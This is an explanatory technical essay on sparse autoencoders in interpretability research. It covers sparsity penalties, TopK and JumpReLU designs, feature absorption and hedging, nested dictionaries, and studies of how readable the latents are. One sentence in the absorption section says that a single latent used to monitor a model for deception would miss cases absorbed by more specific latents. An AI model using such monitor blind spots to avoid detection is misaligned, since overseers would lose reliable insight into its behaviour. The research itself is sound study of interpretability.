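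### Penalties with a falling slope

It is also possible to keep a ReLU encoder and change only the penalty. A tanh penalty has the form

λ Σ tanh(c zⱼ‖dⱼ‖₂),

where c sets how quickly it levels off. The tanh function rises from 0 with a slope of 1 and approaches 1 for large inputs, so a strongly active latent costs about λ whatever its exact activation. For a unit atom, the slope of the penalty starts at λc and falls towards zero, much as in SCAD and MCP. With λ = 0.5, c = 1 and half the squared error, the best coefficients for least-squares values of 3, 1 and 0.2 are 2.995, 0.67 and 0. Soft thresholding gives 2.5, 0.5 and 0.

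The graph of this rule is flat up to 0.5, then climbs more steeply than the diagonal until the two almost meet. A ReLU encoder can only approximate the climbing part with a straight line, using a longer encoder vector and a more negative bias. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar tanh penalty for cross-layer transcoders, relatives of SAEs that predict the outputs of several layers of a language model. These transcoders combine the penalty with JumpReLU, whose output can jump from zero to a positive value at a threshold.

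Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, change the penalty during training. Their method, p-annealing, uses

λ Σ zⱼᵖ

and starts with p = 1, the ordinary L1 penalty. After a number of steps, p falls linearly to 0.2, which brings the penalty closer to L0. For two latents with activations 4 and 0.01, the weaker one accounts for 0.2% of the penalty when p is 1 and 23% when p is 0.2. Training then has much more reason to turn off weak latents and less reason to shrink strong ones.

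Starting with a small p makes the penalty far from convex, and in early experiments Karvonen and colleagues saw training get stuck in local optima. They therefore use the L1 penalty first to find a good region. Lowering p changes the size of the penalty, so after each change they rescale λ to keep the total penalty on recent batches the same. Unlike a Gated SAE, the method needs no second decoder pass.

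They tested it on language models trained on chess and Othello games, where researchers can list in advance many features that an SAE ought to find, such as a knight on f3. For each feature, they found the latent that best predicted it, then averaged these latents' scores. SAEs with p-annealing consistently scored higher than SAEs with a constant L1 penalty and about as high as Gated SAEs. Both methods also greatly reduced shrinkage, but Gated SAEs sometimes preserved the language model's predictions better than SAEs with p-annealing.

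A third option is to penalise the ratio ‖z‖₁/‖z‖₂. The ratio is 1 for (2, 0) and 1.41 for (0.5, 0.5), so it correctly ranks (2, 0) as sparser, which the L1 norm alone does not. Multiplying all activations by the same factor doesn't change the ratio, so penalising it creates no overall shrinkage. If k activations are equal and the rest are zero, the squared ratio is exactly k. For unequal activations, it gives an effective number of active latents.

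However, the ratio can distort the relative strengths of activations. For the code (3, 1), its slope is negative in the first coefficient and positive in the second, so minimising it pushes the larger activation up and the smaller one down. Whether a latent's activation grows or shrinks depends on the other latents, so the ratio doesn't correspond to any fixed thresholding rule.

### New problems

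Hard thresholding brings back the discontinuity that Fan and Li wanted to avoid. With TopK, a latent can drop from its full activation to zero because another latent has become slightly stronger. Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out that jumps also cause problems for integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much an input contributes to an output by adding up slopes along a path. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and a pre-activation rises from 0 to 2. The activation also rises from 0 to 2, but its slopes add up to only 1.5 because they leave out the jump of 0.5 at the threshold.

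Dead latents remain common unless training includes steps to prevent them. In TopK, a latent outside the k largest receives no gradient on that input, even if its pre-activation is positive. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents were dead when they took no such steps. They reduced the share to 7% in their largest SAE by initializing the encoder vectors to equal the atoms and adding an auxiliary loss. Gated SAEs with the original loss needed resampling, but in *Jumping Ahead* Rajamanoharan and colleagues no longer needed it after weighting the L1 penalty by each atom's length.

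A TopK SAE can also overfit to its value of k. Gao and colleagues trained SAEs with one k and then let more latents be active at test time. As the number of active latents rose, the reconstruction improved a little and then became substantially worse. The extra latents had played no part in the reconstruction during training, so nothing had made their activations accurate. Training for two values of k at once reduces this problem, for example by adding one eighth of the reconstruction error at 4k to the error at k. The SAE then works over a wide range of k but is slightly worse at the original value.

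JumpReLU and TopK SAEs also tend to have more latents that activate on over 10% of inputs than Gated SAEs do. This may be because an L1 penalty grows with activation strength, while an L0 penalty or a fixed limit on the number of active latents does not depend on strength. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found these frequent latents harder to interpret, but they made up less than 0.06% of the total, or fewer than 80 in an SAE with about 131,000 latents.

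Yin, Townsend and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Sparse Autoencoder*, respond to these trade-offs by learning the activation function. They use a ratio of two polynomials, cut off at zero and shared by all latents, which adds only 20 parameters to an SAE. Training starts from an existing SAE, with the ratio set to imitate its activation function, then adjusts all the weights while holding L0 constant. On three language models, this improved the reconstructions of L1, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs. For the L1 SAEs, most of the gain disappeared when Yin and colleagues kept the activation function fixed during the extra training. This is further evidence that the ReLU accounts for some of the disadvantage of L1 SAEs, separately from their directions.

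### An L1 penalty on the latents that TopK drops

Since the purpose of TopK was to get rid of the L1 penalty, researchers had little reason to combine the two. Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026), in *Beyond the Hard Budget*, show that the combination can help. They leave the k selected latents alone and apply the L1 penalty to the positive activations that TopK drops:

λ Σ max(uⱼ, 0), summed over the latents not selected for the input.

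These activations don't contribute to the reconstruction, so shrinking them does no direct harm. In an ordinary TopK SAE, they can take any value below the cut-off. The penalty pushes them towards zero, which widens the gap between a latent's activations on the inputs it represents and those on inputs where it narrowly misses selection. To avoid killing latents, Jacquier and colleagues penalise only latents that TopK selects for at least one input in the batch. If a latent were never selected, the penalty would shrink its activations and the reconstruction error would do nothing to counter it.

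They trained SAEs with 8,192 latents on the outputs of three image models. Their main measure is a monosemanticity score, which is high when the images that activate a latent most strongly resemble one another. They also tried adding the L1/L2 ratio to TopK instead. These are the mean scores at k = 32:

| Image model and dataset | TopK | With L1 on dropped latents | With L1/L2 ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
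| ViT, ImageNet | 0.346 | 0.474 | 0.414 |
| ViT, Open Images | 0.189 | 0.290 | 0.265 |
| CLIP, ImageNet | 0.498 | 0.526 | 0.503 |
| CLIP, Open Images | 0.416 | 0.445 | 0.425 |
| SigLIP2, ImageNet | 0.586 | 0.594 | 0.586 |
| SigLIP2, Open Images | 0.536 | 0.546 | 0.538 |

The first row shows the largest gain in the study. There the SAE explained 77.6% of the variance without the penalty and 78.0% with it, so the improvement did not worsen reconstruction. The gains for SigLIP2 are much smaller. Results were similar for a measure based on image labels, the average share of a latent's activating images that belonged to its most common class. This share rose from 24% to 38% for ViT on ImageNet, but only from 29% to 31% for SigLIP2.

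The L1 penalty tended to reduce the number of dead latents, while the ratio penalty tended to increase it. But the ratio penalty also made the SAE less sensitive to the value of k at test time, because it concentrates the code in fewer latents. All these experiments used image models, and it remains open whether the gains for language models would be as large as those for ViT or as small as those for SigLIP2.

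### Current practice

Plain L1 SAEs now serve mainly as a baseline, according to the survey by Barez and colleagues. The large public collections of SAEs use other designs. Gemma Scope (for Gemma 2) and Gemma Scope 2 (for Gemma 3) use JumpReLU, and Llama Scope (for Llama 3.1 8B) uses TopK. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses JumpReLU for a collection covering three Qwen3 models, citing its slightly better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction in earlier work and its ability to vary the number of active latents between inputs. Those SAEs were trained towards a target L0 of 80 or 160, which addresses the complaint of Bussmann and colleagues that JumpReLU users have to search for the right λ. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses BatchTopK for all its SAEs, with a fixed threshold after training.

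Barez and colleagues recommend TopK when computing power is limited, because there is no λ to tune. JumpReLU has given the best reconstructions at equal sparsity, but users have to choose λ, the width of the window and the initial thresholds. Gated SAEs need more tuning than TopK but less than JumpReLU.

The replacements do better than L1 SAEs in direct comparisons, which mostly date from 2024. Gao and colleagues found that TopK had a lower reconstruction error at equal L0, and that its lead grew with the number of latents. TopK also generally did better when they tested how well the best single latent could predict the labels in 61 classification tasks, such as the language of a text. Many later comparisons leave out L1 SAEs. *Jumping Ahead*, Bussmann and colleagues, and Zhu and colleagues compare the replacements only with one another.

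It is less certain that the replacements are more useful in practice. Barez and colleagues note that shrinkage makes the dictionaries of L1 SAEs look worse than they are in comparisons of reconstruction. Citing the benchmark SAEBench, they add that a better balance of sparsity and reconstruction does not reliably improve performance on other tasks. Two SAEs of the same type can also learn substantially different latents when only the random seed changes, and few comparisons check whether two types differ more than two seeds do.

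## Which dictionaries a sparsity penalty prefers

Because an SAE learns its dictionary, it can lower the sparsity penalty by changing the atoms so that common inputs have codes with smaller L1 norms. The new atoms may not match the model's features.

If all atoms have length 1, the projected cross-polytope fits inside the Euclidean unit ball, so the L1 norm of a code for x is at least the Euclidean length of x. The two are equal only if some atom points along x. An L1 penalty therefore favours atoms that point along common activation vectors, even when those vectors are sums of several features.

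### Merging features that occur together

If two orthogonal features always occur together, each with strength 1, a dictionary with one unit-length atom for each feature gives the code (1, 1), whose L1 norm is 2. A single unit-length atom halfway between them needs a coefficient of √2, or about 1.414. Both dictionaries rebuild the input exactly, so the merged atom has the lower loss. The difference grows with the number of features, because the L1 norm is k with k separate atoms and √k with one merged atom.

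If each feature sometimes occurs alone, the merged atom can't replace the two single ones. It takes up a third latent, which could otherwise represent a third feature. Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?*, argues that an SAE may then leave out the third feature if it is rare. For orthogonal features of strength 1 and exact lasso codes, we can compute when this happens:

- Each time the pair occurs, the merged atom lowers the loss by (2 − √2)λ − ½λ².
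- Each time the third feature occurs, the lack of an atom for it raises the loss by ½(1 − λ)².

For λ = 0.1, merging gives the lower loss if the pair is more than 7.6 times as common as the third feature. For λ = 0.01, the pair has to be more than 84 times as common. For λ = 0.5, merging still has the lower loss even if the third feature is somewhat more common than the pair. Lowering λ protects rare features but weakens the pressure towards sparse codes.

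A fourth latent could represent the third feature, unless another mixture of the first two lowers the loss more. When the strengths of those two vary, one merged atom fits only one ratio between them. With just the two single atoms, the L1 norm can be up to 41% above the Euclidean length of the input. A merged atom halfway between them cuts this to 8%, and two more atoms, one in each gap, cut it to 2%. These reductions shrink quickly, but real data contain many groups of related features, and merged atoms can lower the L1 norm in each group. A commenter on Till's post considered the extreme case of unlimited width, where every input can have its own latent. The codes then are as sparse as possible and have the lowest possible L1 penalty, but they explain nothing about the data.

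Small dictionaries have limited room for merged atoms because each combination of features needs its own latent, while wider SAEs can hold many more. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the example of three colours and three shapes. Six latents can represent every coloured shape with two active at a time, and nine latents, one for each combination, can do so with only one active. For 100 colours and 100 shapes, the numbers would be 200 and 10,000 latents.

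Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, tested the argument on a network that compresses four features into two dimensions. Every input combined one feature from each of two pairs, such as a colour and a shape. Over a range of learning rates and L1 coefficients, the SAEs mostly learned atoms for the combinations. Commenters objected that this was hardly a failure, because with inputs built this way, nothing in the data singled out the original directions, and Anders largely agreed.

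### Splitting in wider SAEs

Bricken and colleagues found that one latent in a small SAE often corresponds to several more specific latents in a larger one, which they called feature splitting. Their SAE with 512 latents had one for the word "the" in mathematical prose. Their SAE with 16,384 latents had separate ones for "the" in complex analysis and "the" in topology and abstract algebra. They suggested that wider SAEs might be converging on the model's own features, which would be even more specific. Till suggests instead that if the model has separate features for "the", for mathematics and for topology, then the specific latents are merged atoms, and a wider SAE has room for rarer combinations.

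Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of different sizes by moving latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one, both trained on GPT-2 Small. If a latent's atom had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every atom in the smaller SAE, adding it usually lowered the reconstruction error, so it represented something the smaller SAE had missed. Adding more similar latents usually raised the error, because the SAE then represented the same information twice. Some of these resembled several of the smaller SAE's latents, a pattern that merging latents would produce but splitting a single latent would not. Larger SAEs therefore seem to add new features and recombine old ones.

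They then trained a second SAE on the atoms of the first. The second SAE split the atom of a latent for Einstein into parts that stood for scientists, Germany and famous people, among other things.

### Absorption

Merging needs no extra latent when one feature implies another. The word "short" always starts with S, so a feature for this word never occurs without the feature for the letter. Let f₁ be the direction for "starts with S" and f₂ the direction for "short", orthogonal and both with strength 1. Other words with S then have the activation vector f₁, and "short" has f₁ + f₂. Two different dictionaries rebuild both vectors exactly:

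| Atoms | Code for other S words | Code for "short" | L1 norm for "short" | L0 for "short" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ and f₂ | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| f₁ and (f₁ + f₂)/√2 | (1, 0) | (0, 1.414) | 1.414 | 1 |

The second dictionary has a lower sparsity penalty, but its first latent stays off for "short" although it is on for every other word with S. Someone who looked at a sample of its activations would mistake it for a reliable detector of the letter. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) call this feature absorption because the specific latent has absorbed the general direction.

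An SAE's encoder can easily produce the absorbed code. If the general latent has the encoder vector f₁ − f₂, its pre-activation is 1 for f₁ and 0 for f₁ + f₂. This encoder vector has a negative component along the specific feature, while the latent's atom remains f₁. The specific latent can use √2 f₂ as its encoder vector.

Chanin and colleagues prove that the L1 penalty falls steadily on the way to absorption. Let the specific atom point along f₂ + δf₁, and let the general latent's activation on "short" be 1 − δ. Their proof gives an L1 norm of 2 − δ, because it lets the specific atom grow longer as δ increases. With atoms of length 1, the norm is

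1 − δ + √(1 + δ²).

This also falls steadily, from 2 at δ = 0 to 1.414 at δ = 1, so gradient descent can reach absorption in small steps.

A toy experiment used an L1 SAE with four latents, trained on four orthogonal features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one feature (the specific one) occurred only together with another (the general one), the SAE showed absorption between those two and still recovered the others. If the strength of the general feature varied slightly, absorption was only partial. The general latent's activation was then 0.22 when the specific feature was present and 1 when it was absent.

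Removing shrinkage does not prevent absorption, because absorption also lowers L0. In the example, it lowers the L1 norm for "short" by 29% but halves L0, so the incentive is even stronger in a JumpReLU SAE trained with an L0 penalty. TopK has no penalty, but its limit on active atoms has the same effect. With k = 1, separate atoms leave a squared error of 1 on "short", and the absorbed atom leaves none.

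An L0 penalty can also remove the specific atoms. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use the word "absorption" for this case, in which a general atom for fruit replaces the atoms for apples, bananas and pears. Suppose k kinds of fruit occur together. Each contributes a shared direction of length 1 and a direction of its own with length α. Separate atoms rebuild the input exactly at a cost of λk. The general atom costs only λ but leaves a squared error of α²k, so it is cheaper when

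λ > α²k/(k − 1).

For α = 0.5 and a squared error without a factor of one half, the threshold is 0.5 for two kinds of fruit and 0.33 for four. With only one kind present, the specific atom always gives a lower loss, which is why "short" has its own latent in the earlier example. When Zhang and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on synthetic data, the switch happened close to the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, the SAEs kept a general atom alongside atoms for what was specific to each child.

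### The first-letter test

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in language models by studying the first letter of a word, because they needed a feature whose correct values they knew. They trained linear probes (simple classifiers) to predict the letter from the activations of Gemma 2 2B, then compared the probes with latents from Gemma Scope SAEs, which each have about 16,000 or 65,000 latents.

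In one of these SAEs, latent 6510 looked like a detector for words that start with S, but it was off for "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", was on. The cosine similarity between latent 1085's atom and the probe's direction was 0.12, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But latent 1085 was about five times as active as latent 6510 is when on, so it contributed a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. Switching off latent 1085 had by far the largest effect on the model's answer. After Chanin and colleagues removed the probe's direction from its atom, switching it off no longer had a significant effect. The model evidently used the "starts with S" direction for "short", and latent 1085 supplied it.

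They turned this test into a measure:

1. For each letter, find the latents that detect it. A further latent counts as part of a split feature if it raises the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by more than 0.03.
2. Collect the words that the probe classifies correctly although all these latents are off.
3. For each such word, estimate how much the model's preference for the right letter would fall if each active latent were off.
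4. Count an absorption if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe, and its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.

The absorption rate is the number of absorptions divided by the number of words the probe classifies correctly. Every SAE tested showed absorption. The tests covered hundreds of JumpReLU SAEs from Gemma Scope, as well as L1 SAEs for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B and TopK SAEs for Llama 3.2 1B. Wider and sparser SAEs had higher rates.

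The true rates are probably higher still, because the measure misses cases in which several latents share the absorbed direction or the general latent remains weakly active. The measure also doesn't work beyond layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has moved the information about the letter to another token. First letters are an unusually clean hierarchy, so the rates could be quite different for other concepts.

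### Hedging in narrow SAEs

Absorption gets worse as SAEs become wider, but making them narrower causes another problem, which Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, call feature hedging. Suppose an SAE has one latent and no offset. On 30% of inputs f₁ occurs alone, on 10% f₁ and f₂ occur together, and the rest contain neither. An atom along f₁ has an average squared error of 0.1. The atom with the lowest error is about 0.96f₁ + 0.29f₂, which tilts 17 degrees towards f₂ and reduces the error to 0.07. Squaring gives one large error more weight than several small ones, so an atom tilted slightly towards f₂ has a lower average squared error than one that ignores f₂.

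Chanin and colleagues found that a stronger L1 penalty didn't solve this, because f₂ never occurs without f₁, so the tilted latent is active on the same inputs as before. Features that are merely correlated can also mix. If they tend to occur together, the atom again tilts towards the second feature, although a strong enough L1 penalty prevented this in one test. If they tend to exclude each other, the atom includes a negative component of the second feature, and the penalty doesn't help.

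| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Sparsity penalty or limit | Reconstruction error |
| Which features have a latent | Both | Only one |
| Effect on the general latent | Changes its encoder vector | Changes its encoder vector and atom alike |
| In wider SAEs | Worse | Better |
| Features involved | One implies the other | Any correlated features |

To measure hedging in Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training. If an old atom contained part of a feature that now had its own latent, it should lose that part. They measured how far the old atoms moved along the new ones and subtracted the movement along random directions. Hedging was far stronger in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but still present in those with 65,536. Plain L1 had a rare advantage here, as L1 SAEs showed less hedging than BatchTopK SAEs, perhaps because the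 L1 penalty discourages mixing among positively correlated features.

### The wrong number of active latents

Features can also mix when the dictionary has an atom for each of them but the SAE allows too few atoms to be active at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained BatchTopK SAEs on 50 correlated features, of which 11 were active on average. With an L0 of 11, the SAE recovered all 50 features. With an L0 of 5, every atom contained parts of other features, and with an L0 of 18, some atoms were mixed but many were correct.

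At an L0 of 5, the mixed dictionary had a squared error of 2.73 and the correct one 4.88. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary isn't even a local minimum, so training that starts there moves away from it. This casts doubt on the usual way to compare SAE designs, by reconstruction error at equal L0, because if L0 is too low, a method that finds the right features will have a higher error than one that mixes them.

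Too low an L0 early in training can cause lasting errors in the dictionary. The SAE still learned the right features when L0 started at 20 and fell to the correct 11 during training, but many atoms remained wrong when L0 started at 2 and rose to 11. JumpReLU SAEs were less sensitive to their settings, since L0 stayed near 11 for a wide range of λ.

Nobody knows the correct L0 for a language model. As a guide, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest the average absolute cosine similarity between atoms, because atoms that contain parts of the same features are more alike. In the toy model, this similarity was lowest at the correct L0. In SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, and probes that used a few latents to detect known concepts worked best near that L0. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, which suggests that their atoms mix features. The measure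 is less useful for finding the best L0, because at one Gemma layer it hardly changed over a wide range of higher L0s.

### Nested and ordered dictionaries

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, try to prevent absorption by changing the reconstruction error. Their SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, put the latents in a fixed order and minimise

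Σ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖₂², summed over several sizes m,

where x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents only. The first latents have to rebuild the input as well as they can without the later ones, so they tend to learn general features.

In the two-feature example, suppose the inner dictionary contains only the general latent, while the full dictionary contains both latents. If the general latent is off whenever f₂ occurs, the inner reconstruction misses f₁ as well as f₂ on 10% of inputs. Missing f₁ adds 0.05 to the average loss, measured as half the squared error. With an L1 penalty of λ = 0.1 at both levels, absorption reduces the average penalty by only about 0.016, so it no longer lowers the total loss.

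For Gemma 2 2B, Bussmann and colleagues trained Matryoshka SAEs with 65,536 latents and five nested sizes, the smallest with 2,048. At an L0 of 40, the absorption rate was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK. On average, the Matryoshka SAE needed one latent per first letter, while BatchTopK split the information across three. However, the Matryoshka SAE explained 70% of the variance, compared with 72% for BatchTopK, and took about 50% longer to train. In a small model trained on children's stories, they also saw absorption appear as ordinary SAEs grew. An SAE with 300 latents had one for female words. In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer responded to the name Lily, which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents kept a general latent for female words that still responded to Lily.

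However, the inner dictionaries are narrow SAEs, so they are prone to hedging. In the example, the inner dictionary has a single latent, and the atom with the lowest error tilts towards f₂, as before. *Feature Hedging* therefore proposes giving the inner levels less weight. Hedging adds a positive amount of the specific feature to the general latent's encoder vector and absorption adds a negative amount, so the two can cancel. In a toy model with one general and three specific features, a weight of 0.25 on the inner level gave almost perfect latents. On Gemma 2 2B, giving each level three quarters of the weight of the next larger level improved several benchmark scores over both ordinary SAEs and standard Matryoshka SAEs. But no single set of weights will balance the two effects for every feature.

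Other papers change the objective differently. *C²R* (2026) attributes splitting and absorption to sparsity objectives that treat each input separately, and adds a penalty meant to make latents consistent across inputs. *Tree SAE* (2026) learns a hierarchy of features directly.

Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, take nesting to its limit by treating every latent as the end of its own inner dictionary. This gives each latent a definite position, whereas latents within one Matryoshka level can trade places without changing the loss. They prove that the ordered loss recovers the true atoms in order of frequency, provided the codes have at most m non-zeros and every set of 2m true atoms is linearly independent. The proof requires that only one dictionary can rebuild the data so sparsely. A strict hierarchy breaks that assumption,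 since the absorbed dictionary in the "short" example rebuilds the same data with even fewer active latents.

On synthetic data with 100 atoms in 80 dimensions, the ordered SAE's atoms had an average cosine similarity of 0.81 with the true ones, compared with 0.50 for a Matryoshka SAE and 0.48 for an ordinary one. On Gemma 2 2B, ordered SAEs were more consistent across seeds than Matryoshka SAEs in the order of their latents and in their earliest atoms, but their atoms were less consistent over the whole dictionary.

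### When a merged atom is the right unit

Whether a merged or split atom is a mistake depends partly on what the SAE is for. *A is for Absorption* describes an SAE with one latent for words that start with a capital L and another for words that start with a lowercase l. This split needn't be a problem, because both latents are easy to find and some users will want the distinction. Leask and colleagues doubt that SAEs can find a single correct set of units, and are unsure whether one exists. They recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

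If "short" always implies "starts with S", the data contain only f₁ and f₁ + f₂, and both dictionaries rebuild them perfectly, so reconstruction alone can't decide between them. Evidence about how the model uses these directions can help. In the first-letter test, the model's answer depended on the general "starts with S" direction inside the "short" latent, so separate atoms describe that computation better.

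Absorption is harder to justify than splitting, because the general latent seems to cover every instance of a concept when it doesn't. Someone who used a single latent to monitor a model for deception would miss every case that a more specific latent had absorbed.

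## How far sparse latents are interpretable

A unit that is rarely active can still respond to unrelated things. In the earlier example from Bricken and colleagues, with a single on-off neuron and four features, the loss is lower when the neuron responds to two features than when it responds to one, so training favours the neuron that is harder to interpret.

This example uses cross-entropy, the loss for predicting the next token. SAEs minimise squared error instead, which removes the advantage. Let the four features be orthogonal vectors of length 1, and let the network return one vector when the neuron is on and another when it is off. If the neuron responds to one feature, the network rebuilds that feature exactly and returns the average of the other three for each of them, so the average squared error is 0.5. If the neuron responds to two, the network returns the average of whichever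 pair contains the input feature, and the error is again 0.5. An L1 penalty then favours the single feature, because with an atom of length 1 the average activation is 0.29 for one feature and 0.5 for two.

A sparsity penalty can therefore favour readable latents, but only if the language model represents properties as directions that add up and only a few of those properties are active on any one input. The SAE's atoms also have to match the directions, and its encoder has to activate each atom when the property is present. An SAE returns a sparse sum of directions even if the model doesn't work this way, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues warn that researchers may then draw wrong conclusions. They add that a faithful and readable decomposition would be useful even if it missed some non-linear part of the model's computation.

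### Early ratings of L1 latents

The first evidence came from SAEs with an L1 penalty. In the study by Bricken and colleagues, one of the authors rated latents and neurons without knowing which was which. Neurons that respond to several things often look consistent to someone who reads only the texts that activate them most, so the researchers divided each unit's range of activations into 11 intervals and sampled examples from all of them. The score reflected how confident the rater was in an explanation, how well the explanation fit the activations and the unit's effect on the next token, and how specific it was.

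A rater scored 412 intervals from 162 latents and neurons. A score above 8 meant that a unit was quite interpretable, and 0 meant that the rater could not think of any explanation. The median was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons. The gap is large, but there was only one rater, and the sample left out the 460 of 4,096 latents that were dead or almost never active.

A latent for Arabic script shows why the lower activation intervals matter. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activate the latent. That share is 98% for activations above 5 but only 25% for the weakest ones. Bricken and colleagues suggest that an atom at a slight angle to the right direction could cause the latent to activate on other tokens.

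The language model Claude also wrote an explanation of each latent and used it to predict the latent's activations on new text. Its predictions were clearly better for latents than for neurons. In a second test, Claude used the explanation to predict which tokens a latent makes more likely to come next. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for random guessing. The second test gives more evidence about the model, because SAE training uses only the layer's activations, not their effects on the output.

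Cunningham and colleagues used automated ratings to compare latents with directions chosen by other methods. GPT-4 described each direction, and the score was the correlation between the activations predicted from the description and the real ones. With 150 directions from each method, latents scored far higher than the alternatives in the early layers of Pythia-70M. By layer 4 they did about as well as independent component analysis, an older method for separating mixed signals, and in the last layer they had almost no advantage. The latents' absolute scores were also modest. The first five in layer 1 scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19.

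Another of their experiments isolates the effect of the L1 penalty. The larger model Pythia-410M had to complete sentences such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to". Cunningham and colleagues ran the model on a version with Vanessa instead of Bob, copied some of the latents' activations into the original run, and measured how close the predictions came to those for the Vanessa version. They needed to copy fewer latents than principal components (the directions of greatest variance) to get equally close. A dictionary trained without the L1 penalty (λ = 0) did not have this advantage, so the advantage came from sparsity. But a larger λ made the reconstructions less accurate, which limited how close the predictions could get.

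### Board games with known features

Karvonen and colleagues used chess and Othello models, where latents can be tested against known features. These models are trained only on lists of moves, but simple classifiers can recover the state of the board from their activations. For chess, the properties to look for included each of the 12 kinds of piece on each of the 64 squares.

Besides coverage, the average F1 score of the best latent for each property, Karvonen and colleagues measured board reconstruction. This method first looks for latents that are at least 95% reliable as a sign of some property on 1,000 games. It then uses them to predict the boards in another 1,000 games. The table gives the best result for any type of SAE, so L1 SAEs alone may do worse:

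| | Chess: coverage | Chess: reconstruction | Othello: coverage | Othello: reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on a model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on the trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The low scores for random weights show that the SAEs found something the models had learned. The difference between coverage and reconstruction suggests that many latents represent common arrangements of pieces. A latent for an arrangement that includes a knight on f3 reliably indicates that each piece in the arrangement is on its square, but it is off for most other boards with a knight on f3. Many such latents together can describe a board well, even if few of them correspond to a single piece on a single square.

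The probes predictably did better because they were trained with the right answers. Their near-perfect scores show that the models represent the squares linearly, so the low coverage comes from a poor match between the directions and the latents. However, the researchers chose the properties, and the models may use larger units than single squares.

### Better reconstruction, similar ratings

If sparse reconstruction leads to readable latents, an SAE that reconstructs better with fewer active latents should have more readable ones. Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested this with their Gated SAEs, which typically need half as many active latents as L1 SAEs to reconstruct similarly well. Five people rated 150 latents from SAEs on Pythia-2.8B, and seven rated 192 from SAEs on Gemma-7B. Without knowing which type of SAE a latent came from, they answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether its behaviour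 had an explanation.

With "yes" scored as 2 points, "maybe" as 1 and "no" as 0, Gated latents averaged 0.13 points higher than L1 latents (90% confidence interval 0 to 0.26). The one-sided p-value was 0.060, meaning that a difference at least this large would be expected about 6% of the time if Gated latents were no more interpretable than L1 latents. The difference was less clear for each model separately (p = 0.15 and p = 0.13).

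This suggests that a large gain in reconstruction brings at most a modest gain in readability. The study was too small to show that the two types are equally readable, and a modest advantage for Gated SAEs remains likely. Raters also paid particular attention to the texts that activated a latent most. Shrinkage barely changes which texts those are, so the study could easily miss any harm that the L1 penalty does to weaker activations.

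### SAEs on random networks

High ratings would mean less if latents from an untrained network received them too. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced each weight matrix with random numbers that had the same mean and variance, then trained SAEs on the resulting activations. They also included models with their initial weights, before any training.

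A language model wrote an explanation for each of 100 latents per SAE. It was then given texts with some tokens marked and had to judge from the explanation whether the marks showed where the latent was active. For the largest model the SAEs were trained on, its scores on this task overlapped between trained and random weights. In a control, that model kept its trained weights but received a new random vector as input for every occurrence of a token, and the scores fell almost to chance.

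The control suggests that the readable latents come from the input text. In a random network, each token still has a fixed input vector, and traces of it survive in later layers. An SAE can therefore learn a latent for the word "file" even though the network has learned nothing about files. That latent is easy to explain and gets a high score. Language is also already sparse, since most words are absent from any given sentence.

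Heap and colleagues did find a measure that separated trained models from random ones, based on how many different tokens activate a latent. Latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens in trained models, while in random models they mostly responded to only one or a few.

Bricken and colleagues had run a similar control by shuffling the weights of their one-layer model. They also found many latents for single tokens, but could not interpret most of the others, and concluded that training gives activations a richer structure. Heap and colleagues likewise found lower scores for random weights in their smallest models. For the board games, they point out that a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare in the data or easy to read from single moves, so a random network has less structure to pass on.

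Heap and colleagues' result applies to any SAE that researchers judge by automated scores alone. It is not a criticism of the L1 penalty, since they used TopK SAEs. They acknowledge that some latents clearly reflect what a model has learned, and suggest that an SAE on a random network may be correctly describing that network's simple computation. Bricken and colleagues' experiments offer a possible answer to the objection. When they set a latent to zero or fixed it at a high value, the model's predictions changed in a way that matched the latent's explanation. We would not expect a latent that only reflected the input to affect the output in this way.

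### Random dictionaries

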